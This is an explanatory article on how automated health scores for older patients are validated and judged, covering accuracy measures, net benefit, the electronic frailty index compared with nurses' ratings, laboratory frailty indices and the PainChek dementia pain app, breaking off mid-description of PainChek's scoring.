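# Automated health scores in the care of older patients: validation, tolerable error and responsibility

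## What an automated health score is and how one is tested

An automated health score is a number or category describing a patient's state or risk, which software computes with little or no manual entry. The software may draw on coded diagnoses and prescriptions in a medical record, blood results, sensor readings or a picture of a face. Clinicians (doctors, nurses, pharmacists and therapists) and care staff (paid carers without a professional licence) act on the result, as do insurers deciding how long to pay for care. These scores are a type of clinical decision support system, which is software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or scores about an individual patient.

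One example is CHA2DS2-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. A man of 70 gets one point for his age and one more if he has diabetes. A doctor can add up the points by hand, or a record system can compute the score from the codes on file. Guidelines have commonly advised a blood-thinning drug for men with two points or more, so two is the trigger threshold, the lowest score that prompts action. If the man has diabetes but the practice never coded it, the software gives him only one point, and he falls below the threshold.

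### Why older patients are hard to score

Such gaps matter more at 85 than at 45 because there is more to record. An older patient may have heart failure, lung disease and kidney disease at once, each with its own drugs, and any of them could cause breathlessness. Some drugs mask the usual signs of illness. A beta-blocker, for example, can keep the pulse down during a serious infection. Pneumonia may cause a fall or confusion without a cough or fever. Much of what a geriatrician wants to know, such as whether the person can still dress or manage the stairs, is seldom recorded in coded form.

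Walsh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Tools in Older Adults When Considering Disposition Decisions*, reviewed tools that help staff choose between sending an older person to an emergency department and arranging care elsewhere. They screened 990 articles and found seven tools, few of which had any formal validation. Only two used vital-sign limits adjusted for age, although age, multiple diseases and multiple drugs all shift what counts as normal and make standard limits less sensitive. The tools are mostly checklists that nurses and paramedics work through, so the findings are better evidence about the patients than about software. In one of the reviewed studies, Grossmann and colleagues (2012) had experts recheck the urgency level that triage nurses had given 519 emergency patients aged 65 or over. The experts disagreed with 132 of the ratings, and in 117 of those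 the nurse had rated the patient as less urgent than the experts did.

Blood tests cannot diagnose frailty or delirium. Frailty is reduced physical reserve, so that a small illness or injury can cause a large decline. Delirium is sudden confusion that comes and goes, usually brought on by illness, surgery or drugs. Clinicians recognise both by examining and watching the patient, and many rate frailty on the Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS), which has nine levels from very fit to terminally ill. The reference standard for a frailty score (the assessment researchers use to judge whether the score is right) is therefore often a clinician's opinion, and clinicians do not always give the same patient the same rating.

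### Comprehensive geriatric assessment

Geriatric medicine's own answer to these difficulties is the comprehensive geriatric assessment, which is slow and needs many people. A team examines an older person's medical, functional, mental and social problems and draws up a single plan around that person's goals. A geriatrician usually leads, working with nurses, physiotherapists, occupational therapists, dietitians, pharmacists and social workers. The team meets to compare findings, carries out the plan and reviews it. In *Cost-effectiveness of comprehensive geriatric assessment*, a review of economic evaluations, fifteen studies reported a full assessment plus a team meeting, and thirteen a follow-up visit as well.

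*Models of care across settings supporting ageing in place* cites a Cochrane review of 29 hospital trials in nine countries, in which patients who received the assessment were more likely to remain at home and less likely to enter residential care over the following year. It also cites a later meta-analysis of 36 studies that linked the assessment to a 23% lower likelihood of entering long-term care. The absolute benefit in hospital is modest. About 595 of every 1,000 assessed patients were alive and at home at follow-up, compared with 561 under usual care, and death rates did not differ.

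There are far too few specialists to assess every older patient. In 2019, Canada had 0.57 full-time geriatricians for every 10,000 people aged 65 and over, or roughly one for every 17,500, according to *Perspectives on which health settings geriatricians should staff*. It is also hard to bring in people from other professions. In the survey *Status of comprehensive geriatric assessment in hospital settings*, 62% of geriatric nurse specialists named weak involvement of the wider team as an obstacle.

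This shortage is the main argument for automated scores. *Frailty*, an article for urologists, sets out the usual order, which is to identify frailty first and arrange the full assessment afterwards. A score can be used to identify frailty or to replace part of the assessment. The second use is much riskier because nobody checks the score when it replaces the team's judgement. When a score only selects patients for the team to see, a false alarm takes up some hours of the team's time, but the team corrects it.

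### Stages of proof

Developers usually begin by checking *agreement with clinicians*. The software and a clinician rate the same patients, and researchers compare the ratings. Good agreement shows that the software can reproduce a clinical judgement, but not that the judgement was right. Software built to match clinicians will also reproduce their mistakes.

If the score is meant to predict an event such as a fall or death, the next step is *prediction in the original data*. Researchers build the score on some of the patients and test it on the others, or use a more elaborate version of this method. This guards against a score that fits only the quirks of one sample. But all the patients come from the same population, with records coded in the same way and tests run by the same laboratory.

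*External validation* means testing the score on patients from a place or period not used to build it. Only such a test can show whether a score still works in one respect on new patients but fails in another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from outside geriatrics, a model named ADNEX that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later team tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. ADNEX still separated malignant from benign tumours well, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

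Researchers can do all of this on stored data. In *live use without changing care*, the software runs on current patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. Researchers learn whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts a ward would get each day and how often the score is missing. Because the output is hidden, they can't learn how clinicians would respond to it, including how often they would follow the software when it is wrong (automation bias).

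An *impact trial* compares patients' care or outcomes with and without the score, ideally by assigning patients, wards or practices at random. Earlier stages of testing cannot show that the score makes anyone better off. Even an accurate score can fail to help patients because staff ignore it, because it repeats what they already knew, or because the action it triggers does not work. A trial that finds no benefit does not by itself show which of these happened. Any benefit found is evidence only for the version of the score and the setting tested.

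The last step is *monitoring after adoption*, which is needed because patients and coding rules change and vendors update their software. According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, regulators increasingly expect records that tie each result to a software version, a set procedure for changes and a surveillance plan written in advance. Monitoring can catch a score that is drifting, but without a comparison group it is weak evidence of benefit. It can also count a useful alert as an error, because when an alert leads nurses to prevent a fall, the statistics record a false alarm.

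Researchers use the TRIPOD+AI checklist to report how a prediction model was built and validated, DECIDE-AI to report its early live evaluation with clinicians, and CONSORT-AI, together with the general *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), to report trials. These standards cover what researchers should disclose, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* rightly cautions that completing a checklist does not certify that a model is clinically useful.

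### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a score flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the score does not flag. A false alarm is a flagged person who does not have the condition, and a missed case is an unflagged person who does. In an invented example, a score with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is used on 1,000 patients in a hospital ward, where 20% have the condition, and on 1,000 patients in a general practice, where 2% do.

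| Per 1,000 patients | Condition in 20% | Condition in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 160 | 196 |
| Flagged in total | 320 | 212 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 7.5% |

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition, drops from one in two to about one in thirteen in the general practice, although the software is the same. There are so many more healthy people than ill people there that the fifth of healthy people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the true cases. Van Calster and colleagues consider PPV more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity or specificity, because a clinician looking at an alert knows that the patient was flagged but not yet whether the patient is ill.

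Plain accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is 80% in both columns, so it does not reveal the problem. In the general practice, software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible improvement over chance. For the invented score, kappa is 0.49 on the ward and 0.11 in the general practice. Researchers also use kappa to compare two clinicians. For ratings on a numerical scale, they often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in a measure that comes from differences between people rather than between repeated measurements of the same person. An ICC near 1 means that repeating the measurement hardly changes the result.

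Many scores give a probability, which can be tested with two more measures before anyone picks a threshold. The AUROC, or c-statistic, is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91 in its new patients. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 30% of people given a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but women with near-certain cancer would be given reassuringly low risks.

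A review of 32 performance measures recommends four things as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility. It also states that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, though developers' announcements often lead with the AUROC.

### How much error is tolerable

A score's utility depends on what happens to the people it flags. Suppose a patient's risk of having the condition is *p*, and the clinician judges acting and waiting to be equally good. Acting brings a benefit with probability *p* and a needless harm with probability 1 − *p*, so *p* × benefit = (1 − *p*) × harm, and the benefit must be (1 − *p*)/*p* times as large as the harm. Missing a case means losing that benefit. Anyone who acts at a risk threshold of *p* therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as (1 −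 *p*)/*p* false alarms.

A doctor who acts at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine false alarms for each cancer found, and one who acts at 20% accepts up to four. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the 10% threshold with a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. When ADNEX's evaluators asked clinicians from different countries what risk would justify advanced surgery, the answers ranged from 5%, or nineteen false alarms per cancer found, to 40%, or one and a half.

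The right value of *p* depends on the action that follows and can't be determined from statistics alone. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two events are equally bad, only people with a heart attack risk of at least 10% should take the drug, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. The same reasoning applies to a frailty score. If a high score leads to a phone call from a nurse, a threshold of 5% may be sensible. If it leads a surgeon to cancel an operation, the threshold should be far higher. At a threshold of 80%, one wrong cancellation counts as much as four missed cases. The threshold can also depend on the patient, since a doctor may reasonably require a higher risk before giving a very old person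 an invasive test.

Net benefit turns this into a single figure. With TP for people correctly flagged, FP for false alarms and *n* for all patients, *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines it as:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

For the invented score on the ward, the net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 160/1,000 − (160/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.160 − 0.018 = 0.142. Using the score is equivalent to finding 14 true cases in every 100 patients with no false alarms. This is better than acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or on everybody, which here has a net benefit of 0.111.

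A little algebra shows that acting on a score is better than acting on nobody when its PPV is above *p*, and better than acting on everybody when the rate of the condition among *unflagged* patients is below *p*. On the ward, the PPV is 50% and the rate among unflagged patients is about 6%, so the score is worth using for any action whose threshold lies between them. In the general practice, the PPV is 7.5%, so at a 10% threshold acting on the score does more harm than switching it off.

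Developers often take a shortcut instead and pick the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method as inconsistent with decision theory because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, software that writes bedside checklists with the help of language models. AgentScore still picks the highest-sum cut-off by default, though users can substitute another rule.

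Net benefit calculations assume that acting on a true case helps the patient, which an impact trial has to establish. They also leave out queues unless someone counts them as a harm. If the invented score flagged 32% of older Canadians for geriatric assessment, each full-time geriatrician would face about 5,600 referrals.

### Use and trust among clinicians

It is hard to establish how many clinicians use such tools. *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals* (Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 151 professionals who care for older people with complex chronic conditions, at home or in long-term care. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States, as part of I-CARE4OLD, an EU-funded project that is building its own prediction tool. Of the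 respondents, 51.7% had used a decision support system at work and 22.5% had used a predictive one. Use of any system ranged from 3 of 20 respondents in Italy to 18 of 20 in Finland, and use of predictive tools ranged from 1 of 20 in Poland to 12 of 26 in the Netherlands.

These figures probably overstate the use of automated scores. Local study leads picked the participants, about 20 per country, and Exmann and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably favoured people interested in innovation. "Decision support" also included memory tests and guidelines that involve no computation. Many respondents seem not to have understood what a predictive tool is. About half the written answers about such tools named something that makes no predictions, and in Italy more people reported using predictions (four) than using any decision support (three). However, the figures may also miss some use,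 because clinicians may not think to mention a score that runs unseen in the record system.

When asked what would help them, respondents most often wanted recommendations, mainly about medication, followed by predictions of risks and outcomes such as falls, frailty, delirium and pressure ulcers. Openness to new technology was high, but across the whole sample it was not significantly associated with actual use, which suggests that systems and workplaces are bigger obstacles than attitudes.

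Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked 18 clinicians from six countries whether they would trust a clinical scoring system generated by AI. The average answer was 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below neutral. When the question added that the system had been externally validated on 50,000 patients, the average rose to 4.39. This was a small convenience sample, and the example scores concerned intensive care, sepsis, respiratory failure and cardiac events, with none specific to old age. The size of the increase is still notable, because a score can rank patients correctly in external validation without changing what happens to them. The questionnaire did not ask about impact trials, and an average of 4.39 left little room for such a trial to raise the rating further.

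## The electronic frailty index compared with nurses' and doctors' ratings

Every general practice in England has software that can score an older patient's frailty without anyone seeing the patient. The electronic frailty index (eFI) uses codes that doctors and nurses have already entered in the patient's record. Andrew Clegg of the University of Leeds and colleagues published it in 2016. It builds on a 2001 proposal by Kenneth Rockwood and Arnold Mitnitski to measure frailty by counting how many health problems a person has, whatever those problems are.

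### How the index works

The eFI covers 36 possible problems, or deficits, all listed in *Identifying Frail Patients by Using Electronic Health Records in Primary Care* (Luo, Liao and colleagues, 2022). They include diseases such as diabetes, symptoms such as dizziness, disabilities such as being housebound, and "social vulnerability". The score is the number of deficits with a matching code in the patient's record, divided by 36. A patient is classed as fit with a score of up to 0.12 (0 to 4 deficits), mildly frail up to 0.24 (5 to 8), moderately frail up to 0.36 (9 to 12), and severely frail above that (13 or more).

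A hypothetical 84-year-old woman has codes in her record for high blood pressure, arthritis, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, hearing loss, urinary incontinence, a fall, dizziness and polypharmacy (taking many regular medicines). These are 9 of the 36 possible deficits, which gives a score of 0.25, so the software classes her as moderately frail. But if the dizziness came from an ear infection that cleared up six years ago, leaving it out would give her 8 deficits, a score of 0.22 and only mild frailty.

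Equal weighting causes a different problem. A man who is housebound, needs care, can't get out of a chair unaided and has a failing memory has four deficits. If the practice has coded nothing else, his score is 0.11 and he counts as fit. Few such men have so short a record, but the example shows how much the score depends on what the practice codes.

The second version, eFI2, deals with both faults. According to the British Geriatrics Society's *Electronic Frailty Index 2 (eFI2)*, the developers examined 79 factors and kept 36, some of them new. Each is now weighted by how strongly it contributes to bad outcomes. Codes for problems that can clear up, such as depression, expire after a set time. The developers also replaced the arbitrary old cut-offs with validated ones: 0.09 for mild frailty, 0.16 for moderate and 0.24 for severe. These can't be compared with the old figures, because the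 score is no longer a simple share.

The developers fitted eFI2 to a combined outcome: a new home care package, a hospital admission for a fall or fracture, a move to a care home, or death. They used the records of about 750,000 patients in Bradford and Wales, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. In external validation, eFI2 had a c-index (or c-statistic) of 0.723, a modest improvement on the original's 0.687.

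The British Geriatrics Society also calls the calibration of eFI2 "very good", but the index's developers, Best, Shuweihdi and colleagues (2025), report "some evidence of miscalibration" in *Development and external validation of the electronic frailty index 2*, with a calibration slope of 1.104. A slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are too close together, so people at high risk do somewhat worse than predicted and people at low risk somewhat better. This error is mild. The model's R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes it explains, is more concerning at 0.064.

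Higher scores on the original index are associated with higher death rates. *Association between the electronic frailty index and mortality in older adults* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from several countries. Compared with fit people, the death rate was 1.81 times as high in people with mild frailty, 2.95 times as high in moderate frailty and 4.41 times as high in severe frailty. Most of the studies adjusted only for age and sex, and their results varied widely. The outlier was a study of 126,600 people in the UK after an emergency admission. Over the next three months, mildly frail patients died at the same rate as fit ones, and severely frail patients at only 1.16 times that rate. The index may therefore do little to distinguish levels of risk among people who are already acutely ill, even if it does so well in the general population.

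None of this shows whether the index identifies the people a clinician would call frail. Both versions have been validated mainly as predictors of events, and a person can be at high risk of dying, from cancer for instance, without being frail.

### Comparisons with clinicians

The eFI performed worst in a comparison from south-east England. In *The Convergent Validity of the electronic Frailty Index (eFI)*, Broad, Carter and colleagues (2020) studied 265 community nursing patients with an average age of nearly 86. Nurses trained for the study rated each patient on the CFS during a routine home visit, without knowing the eFI score. The researchers then divided each measure into two categories, matching CFS levels 6 to 9 with moderate or severe frailty on the eFI.

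| | Nurse: fit or mildly frail | Nurse: moderately or severely frail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| eFI: fit or mildly frail | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| eFI: moderately or severely frail | 76 | 166 | 242 |
| Total | 85 | 180 | 265 |

The eFI put 91% of the patients in the frailer group, and the nurses put 68% there. The published odds ratio of 5.43 is the number of patients only the eFI put in that group (76) divided by the number only the nurses did (14). It shows the direction of the disagreements but not how common they were. Among patients over 80, the split was more uneven, at 57 to 6.

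If the nurses were right, the eFI had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 11%. Its PPV was 69%, but 68% of all the patients were frail, so a flag gave the nurse almost no information. The absence of a flag was no more useful, since the nurses rated 14 of the 23 unflagged patients (61%) as frail. By the net benefit rule, acting on the score made sense only for an action with a risk threshold between 61% and 69%. For an action with a lower threshold, such as a longer visit, the team would have done better to include everyone on its list. Kappa works out at 0.03, although kappa tends to be low when most people fall into one category.

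These patients were mostly housebound, and a whole practice list would include many fitter people whom the index could separate more easily. The result also depends on treating "moderate" as the same on both scales. A higher eFI cut-off might have sorted the patients better. Broad and colleagues suspect that old codes for temporary conditions raised the scores, so that the eFI reflected each patient at their worst. The time limits in eFI2 should remove some of that excess.

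The index did better in other comparisons. Luo and colleagues summarise a British study of 353 people aged 75 or over. The eFI correlated strongly with a frailty index that researchers had compiled for the purpose and with the Edmonton Frail Scale, a short questionnaire and test. It correlated only moderately with the CFS and with the frailty phenotype, which uses grip strength, walking speed and similar signs. The eFI thus correlated more strongly with tools that also add up a list of problems than with a clinician's overall judgement or a physical test.

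*A cross-sectional study examining convergent validity of a frailty index* (Abbasi, Khera and colleagues, 2019) compared the eFI with a full geriatric assessment in 85 patients in Canada. A specially trained nurse carried out the assessments, and a family doctor turned each one into an index of 41 items. The correlation between the two indexes was 0.72, so one accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

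That is a good result, but it doesn't quite test the software, because a research assistant counted the deficits by hand, read the free-text notes as well as the codes, and ignored temporary conditions more than a year old. Both indices also use the same counting method, so some of the correlation comes from the shared design. Correlated scores can still differ, and the eFI was on average 0.05 lower than the index from the full assessment. The eFI put 7 patients in the frailest group, compared with 19 for the full assessment.

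So the eFI overstated frailty in England and understated it in Canada. Both findings can be true because codes for resolved problems raise the score, while uncoded problems, often with memory or daily activities, lower it. Which error is larger will depend on the practice and the patients. Brack, Kynn and colleagues (2023), in *Validated frailty measures using electronic primary care records*, reviewed studies that compared such tools with in-person assessment. The eFI did best of the tools they examined but still had a false positive rate of nearly 50%.

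Software trained directly on clinicians' ratings can still miss most of the patients they consider frail. In *Developing and Validating a Primary Care EMR-based Frailty Definition using Machine Learning*, 52 clinicians in southern Alberta rated 875 of their own patients on the CFS. The definition learned from these ratings had a specificity of 94% but a sensitivity of 28%, so it missed about 110 of the 155 patients rated frail. Either the records lacked the necessary information, or the ratings were too inconsistent for software to learn from.

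### How consistent are the ratings?

All these studies treat a human assessment as the standard. Ellis, Dunnell and colleagues (2025) tested that standard in *Can laboratory test-based frailty indices contribute to frailty screening in emergency departments?* One of them, Rockwood, led the team that created the CFS, so the scale was not being tested only by outsiders.

The researchers studied 74,493 visits by people aged 70 or over to two London emergency departments between 2017 and 2021. Nurses there record a Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS) rating at triage. For the same population, the researchers computed several laboratory indices from blood tests over the previous three years (one year in one version). The basic index is the share of results outside the laboratory's normal range. They left out tests from the month of the visit so that the indices would reflect lasting health rather than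 the current illness.

The researchers could then check how steady each measure was in people who came more than once. The hazard ratio in the table is the number by which the death rate is multiplied for each increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) in the measure.

| Measure | Between-visit ICC | Hazard ratio, death in 90 days | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
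| Nurses' CFS rating | 0.37 | 1.55 | 0.726 |
| Laboratory index, basic version | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.701 |
| Using each test's average result | 0.59 | 1.29 | 0.718 |
| Needing only one month of tests | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.694 |
| Needing ten months of tests | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.702 |
| Basic version plus types of medicine | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.700 |

Only 37% of the variation in the nurses' ratings came from lasting differences between patients. One frequent visitor's rating went from level 1 (very fit) to level 8 (very severely frail) within a few months. Yet the nurses' ratings predicted death within 90 days slightly better than any of the laboratory indices.

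These findings are compatible because a triage nurse sees the patient's usual state and today's illness together. A woman who normally does her own shopping may arrive grey and gasping, and the nurse rates her as frailer than she was last week. At her next visit, for a sprained wrist, the rating drops again. This variation within one person lowers the ICC, but it also improves the forecast, because people who look very ill are more likely to die in the next three months.

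The data support this account. Patients with breathing difficulty got ratings about half a level higher than patients with general weakness, and patients with chest pain got slightly lower ones. Ratings also rose with the National Early Warning Score, which staff compute from vital signs. The long-term laboratory indices showed neither pattern. But acute illness can't be the whole explanation, because the nurses' ratings remained the strongest of the frailty measures after the researchers adjusted for illness severity. The nurses probably also noticed things that no blood test measures, such as how a patient got off the trolley.

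The laboratory indices are stable partly because they reuse the same data. With a three-year window, two visits six months apart share up to 30 months of test results. Shortening the window to one year left the ICC at 0.60, which suggests that overlap doesn't fully explain the stability, though many repeat visits are less than a year apart and so still share some results. Stability also doesn't show that an index measures frailty, since a patient's height would have an ICC close to 1. The version with medicines was the most stable but predicted death no better than the basic one.

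The hazard ratios, 1.55 for the nurses' ratings and 1.29 at best for the blood tests, show a clearer advantage for the nurses than the c-statistics do, at 0.726 and 0.718. Both c-statistics come from models that included age and sex, which account for much of the predictive power in any forecast of death, so the small gap between them doesn't mean that the ratings and the blood tests are nearly interchangeable.

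An ICC of 0.37 between visits reflects changes in the patients as well as disagreement between clinicians. Agreement on the CFS is much higher in calmer settings. In *Agreement between Clinical Frailty Scale-scores based on information from patient interviews*, Jackwert, Holmér and colleagues (2024) had a medical student rate 145 patients on Swedish geriatric wards using only the patients' earlier notes. The student's rating matched the staff's interview-based rating in 102 cases, with a kappa of 0.66, counting near misses as partial agreement. They cite a German study that reached 0.89 with only three raters.

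So the scale is reliable in some settings, but the English health service wants to use it widely in emergency departments. NHS guidance proposes a frailty assessment for everyone over 65 who arrives at hospital, with access to specialist care from level 6 upwards. If ratings vary as much as they did in London, a patient near level 6 may qualify on one visit and not on the next. Many patients also get no rating. Hörlin, Munir Ehrlington and colleagues (2023), in *Is the clinical frailty scale feasible to use in an emergency department*, found that staff in three Swedish departments completed the scale at 47% of visits. These missing ratings are probably the best practical argument for an automated index.

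### What a disagreement proves

Accurate software looks inaccurate when it is judged against inconsistent ratings. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are frail, and that nurses correctly classify 80% of the frail patients and 80% of the others. They will call 320 people frail, of whom 160 are. Software that made no mistakes would flag exactly the 200 frail patients. Measured against the nurses' ratings, it would find only 160 of the 320, so its sensitivity would appear to be 50%. The 40 frail patients the nurses missed would count as false alarms, giving the software an apparent specificity of 94%.

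The Alberta definition had the same pattern of low sensitivity and high specificity. Its 28% therefore can't be read as the software's own success rate, but the pattern doesn't prove that the clinicians were at fault either.

Correlations have a similar limit. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation between the measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.37 for the London nurses' ratings and 0.60 for the basic laboratory index, the limit is about 0.47, even if both measure exactly the same thing. (The limit would be higher for ratings made on the same day, for the reason given above.) Errors can also be related. If a clinician rates a patient after reading the same out-of-date record that the software uses, the two may agree even though both are wrong.

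When the eFI and a clinician disagree, either at least one of them is wrong or they are measuring different things, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Broad and colleagues' conclusion that the eFI overestimates frailty depends on trusting the nurses' ratings. That is reasonable, since trained nurses saw the patients at home and not in a crowded triage area. But the split of 76 to 14 is weaker evidence than it seems. If nine in ten of these patients really were moderately or severely frail, most of the nurses' mistakes would have been to rate patients as too fit, even if the mistakes were random.

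Further evidence could settle whether the eFI or the nurses were right. A second clinician could rate the same patients blind, or a geriatric team could assess the disputed cases. Researchers could also follow the 76 patients whom only the eFI rated frail and see whether they end up needing care as often as the 166 whom both rated frail. If they fare more like the 9 whom neither rated frail, the nurses were right.

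### Newer indices from blood tests and free text

In September 2026 the London group published a much larger study of the laboratory index, *Evaluation of the FI-Lab, a laboratory-based, automated frailty index for acute care* (Ellis, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026). It used data from emergency visits in Boston and London and from 492,703 volunteers in the UK Biobank research cohort. The group recommends basing the index on about 25 commonly ordered tests and computing a score only if the patient has had at least 15 of them. A patient with 6 abnormal results out of 20 scores 0.30.

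Each additional 0.10 on the index (two more abnormal results out of 20) was associated with a death rate over the following year 2.55 times as high in the London hospital and 2.04 times as high in Boston. The c-statistics of the full models were 0.911 and 0.847. They are not directly comparable with the much lower ones in the 2025 study, because the new study included all adults from 18 upwards. A wide age range makes a high c-statistic easier to achieve, since a model that includes age will give a man of 85 a higher risk of dying within a year than a man of 30. The index was less informative in the oldest patients, with hazard ratios of 1.77 to 2.11 among those aged 80 or over, compared with 2.11 to 3.16 between the ages of 30 and 60.

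The two studies also use the same name for different measurements. The 2025 indices deliberately exclude data from the month of the visit. The 2026 index uses the first results within 24 hours of arrival, so a high score may reflect a bad infection as much as lasting frailty. Ellis and colleagues accept that it probably reflects both, but point out that the index also predicted death for up to ten years in the Biobank volunteers, who were not emergency patients. This is good evidence that the index captures something more lasting than acute illness. However, the study did not compare the index with clinicians' ratings, so it doesn't show that a geriatrician would call the same people frail.

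Blood tests at least avoid the problem of missing codes. The alternative is to use what clinicians write. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* explains that falls, incontinence, delirium and similar conditions fit poorly into coding systems organised by disease, so much of the information is in free text. The Swedish student's success with written notes supports this. Yesil Science's *A next-generation electronic frailty index leveraging deep learning on unstructured health records* (2026) presents an index that applies deep learning (many-layered neural networks) to free-text records to extend risk prediction across the full range of frailty. Such an index could take into account that a patient no longer climbs the stairs, if somebody wrote it down. It would need the same comparisons with clinicians as the eFI, and it would be harder to check because nobody can recalculate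 a neural network's score by hand.

### What a high score triggers in England

Since 2017 the contract for general practices in England has required them to identify patients aged over 65 with moderate or severe frailty, and the eFI became the usual first step. *Using the new electronic frailty index (eFI2) to aid frailty identification* (Nimmons, Clegg and Walters, 2024) states that neither the eFI nor the eFI2 is a diagnostic tool, and that before acting on a score a clinician should confirm that the patient is frail and how severely, for example with the CFS. Clegg helped to build both versions, so this is the developers' view of what a score can justify.

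After that confirmation, the practice chooses help to suit the patient. A severely frail person may get a comprehensive geriatric assessment or a conversation about future care. A pharmacist may review the medicines, and a physiotherapist may teach strength and balance exercises. Nimmons and colleagues also warn against adding "frailty" to a record too readily, because patients can read their records and many dislike the word.

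When a clinician checks the eFI's results, a false alarm leads only to a short assessment, but checking everyone flagged is a lot of work. In the original data, the eFI put 12% to 16% of older people in the moderate group and 3% to 4% in the severe group. A practice with 2,000 patients over 65 would have 300 to 400 people to check. These checks can correct false alarms but not missed cases, because nobody reassesses patients with low scores, such as a housebound man with four codes in his record and a score of 0.11.

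*The Electronic Frailty Index (eFI & eFI2)* credits the eFI with preventing about 2,300 falls in its first year, when practices used it to score 2.5 million older people. This summary comes from ARC Yorkshire and Humber, the research collaboration that led the index's development, and gives no method or source for the estimate. The estimate amounts to one fall prevented for roughly every 1,100 people assessed, an effect far too small to see in national figures without a comparison group.

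A score can't prevent a fall by itself, either. To support the estimate, one would need to know how many people received exercise classes or medication reviews *because of* their score, how many would have received them anyway, and how well those measures work. The number may come from a calculation of that sort, with a trial result multiplied by an assumed number of referrals. Without the assumptions, it is best treated as a hope about what the index might achieve. (Forecasting falls in particular is the task of a separate calculator, eFalls.)

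An impact trial could replace the estimate with a measurement. It would have to compare practices that use the score with practices that look for frail patients in their usual way, and both groups would have to offer the same help. If only one group had access to geriatric assessment, the trial would test the assessment and not the score. In both of their papers, Ellis and colleagues call for randomised trials of the laboratory index. Nimmons and colleagues write that research has not yet established whether care organised around frailty scores is cost-effective in general practice.

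The position in the United States is similar. *Gerontologizing the Learning Health System* (Callahan, 2025) describes a 54-deficit version of the eFI that runs in the record system at Wake Forest University School of Medicine in North Carolina. More than 22 published articles link its scores to deaths, injuries from falls, hospital use and complications after surgery. The team is still testing whether the care that follows a high score improves patients' health or quality of life.

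## A smartphone pain score for people with dementia

When a frailty score and a nurse disagree, researchers can follow the patient to see whether their health declines, but pain has no comparable later outcome to check against. The accepted standard is the person's own report, which people with advanced dementia often can't give, so nurses and care staff judge pain from faces, sounds and movements. PainChek, an Australian smartphone app, automates part of that judgement.

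The app is widely used. In *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents, nearly all in Australia and the United Kingdom. Nurses and personal care assistants with two hours of training made most of the assessments.

### How the app reaches a score

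The user first points the phone at the resident's face for three seconds. The software looks for nine small muscle movements taken from the Facial Action Coding System, an anatomical catalogue of facial expressions. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) list them in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*: a lowered brow, raised cheeks, tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip, pulled lip corners, a stretched mouth, parted lips and closed eyes. Each movement the software finds adds one point.

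The user then answers 33 yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds one point. Nine concern the voice (such as groaning), seven movement (guarding a part of the body), seven behaviour (aggression, confusion), four activity (resisting care, altered sleep) and six the body (sweating, a painful medical condition). The app adds up all the points to give a score out of 42. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain, and 16 or more severe pain.

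Most of the score therefore comes from human observation. A face showing all nine signs scores 9 points, which is rated as mild pain, so a resident can reach the moderate category only if the user ticks at least three boxes. Seven ticks with none of the facial signs are also rated as mild pain.

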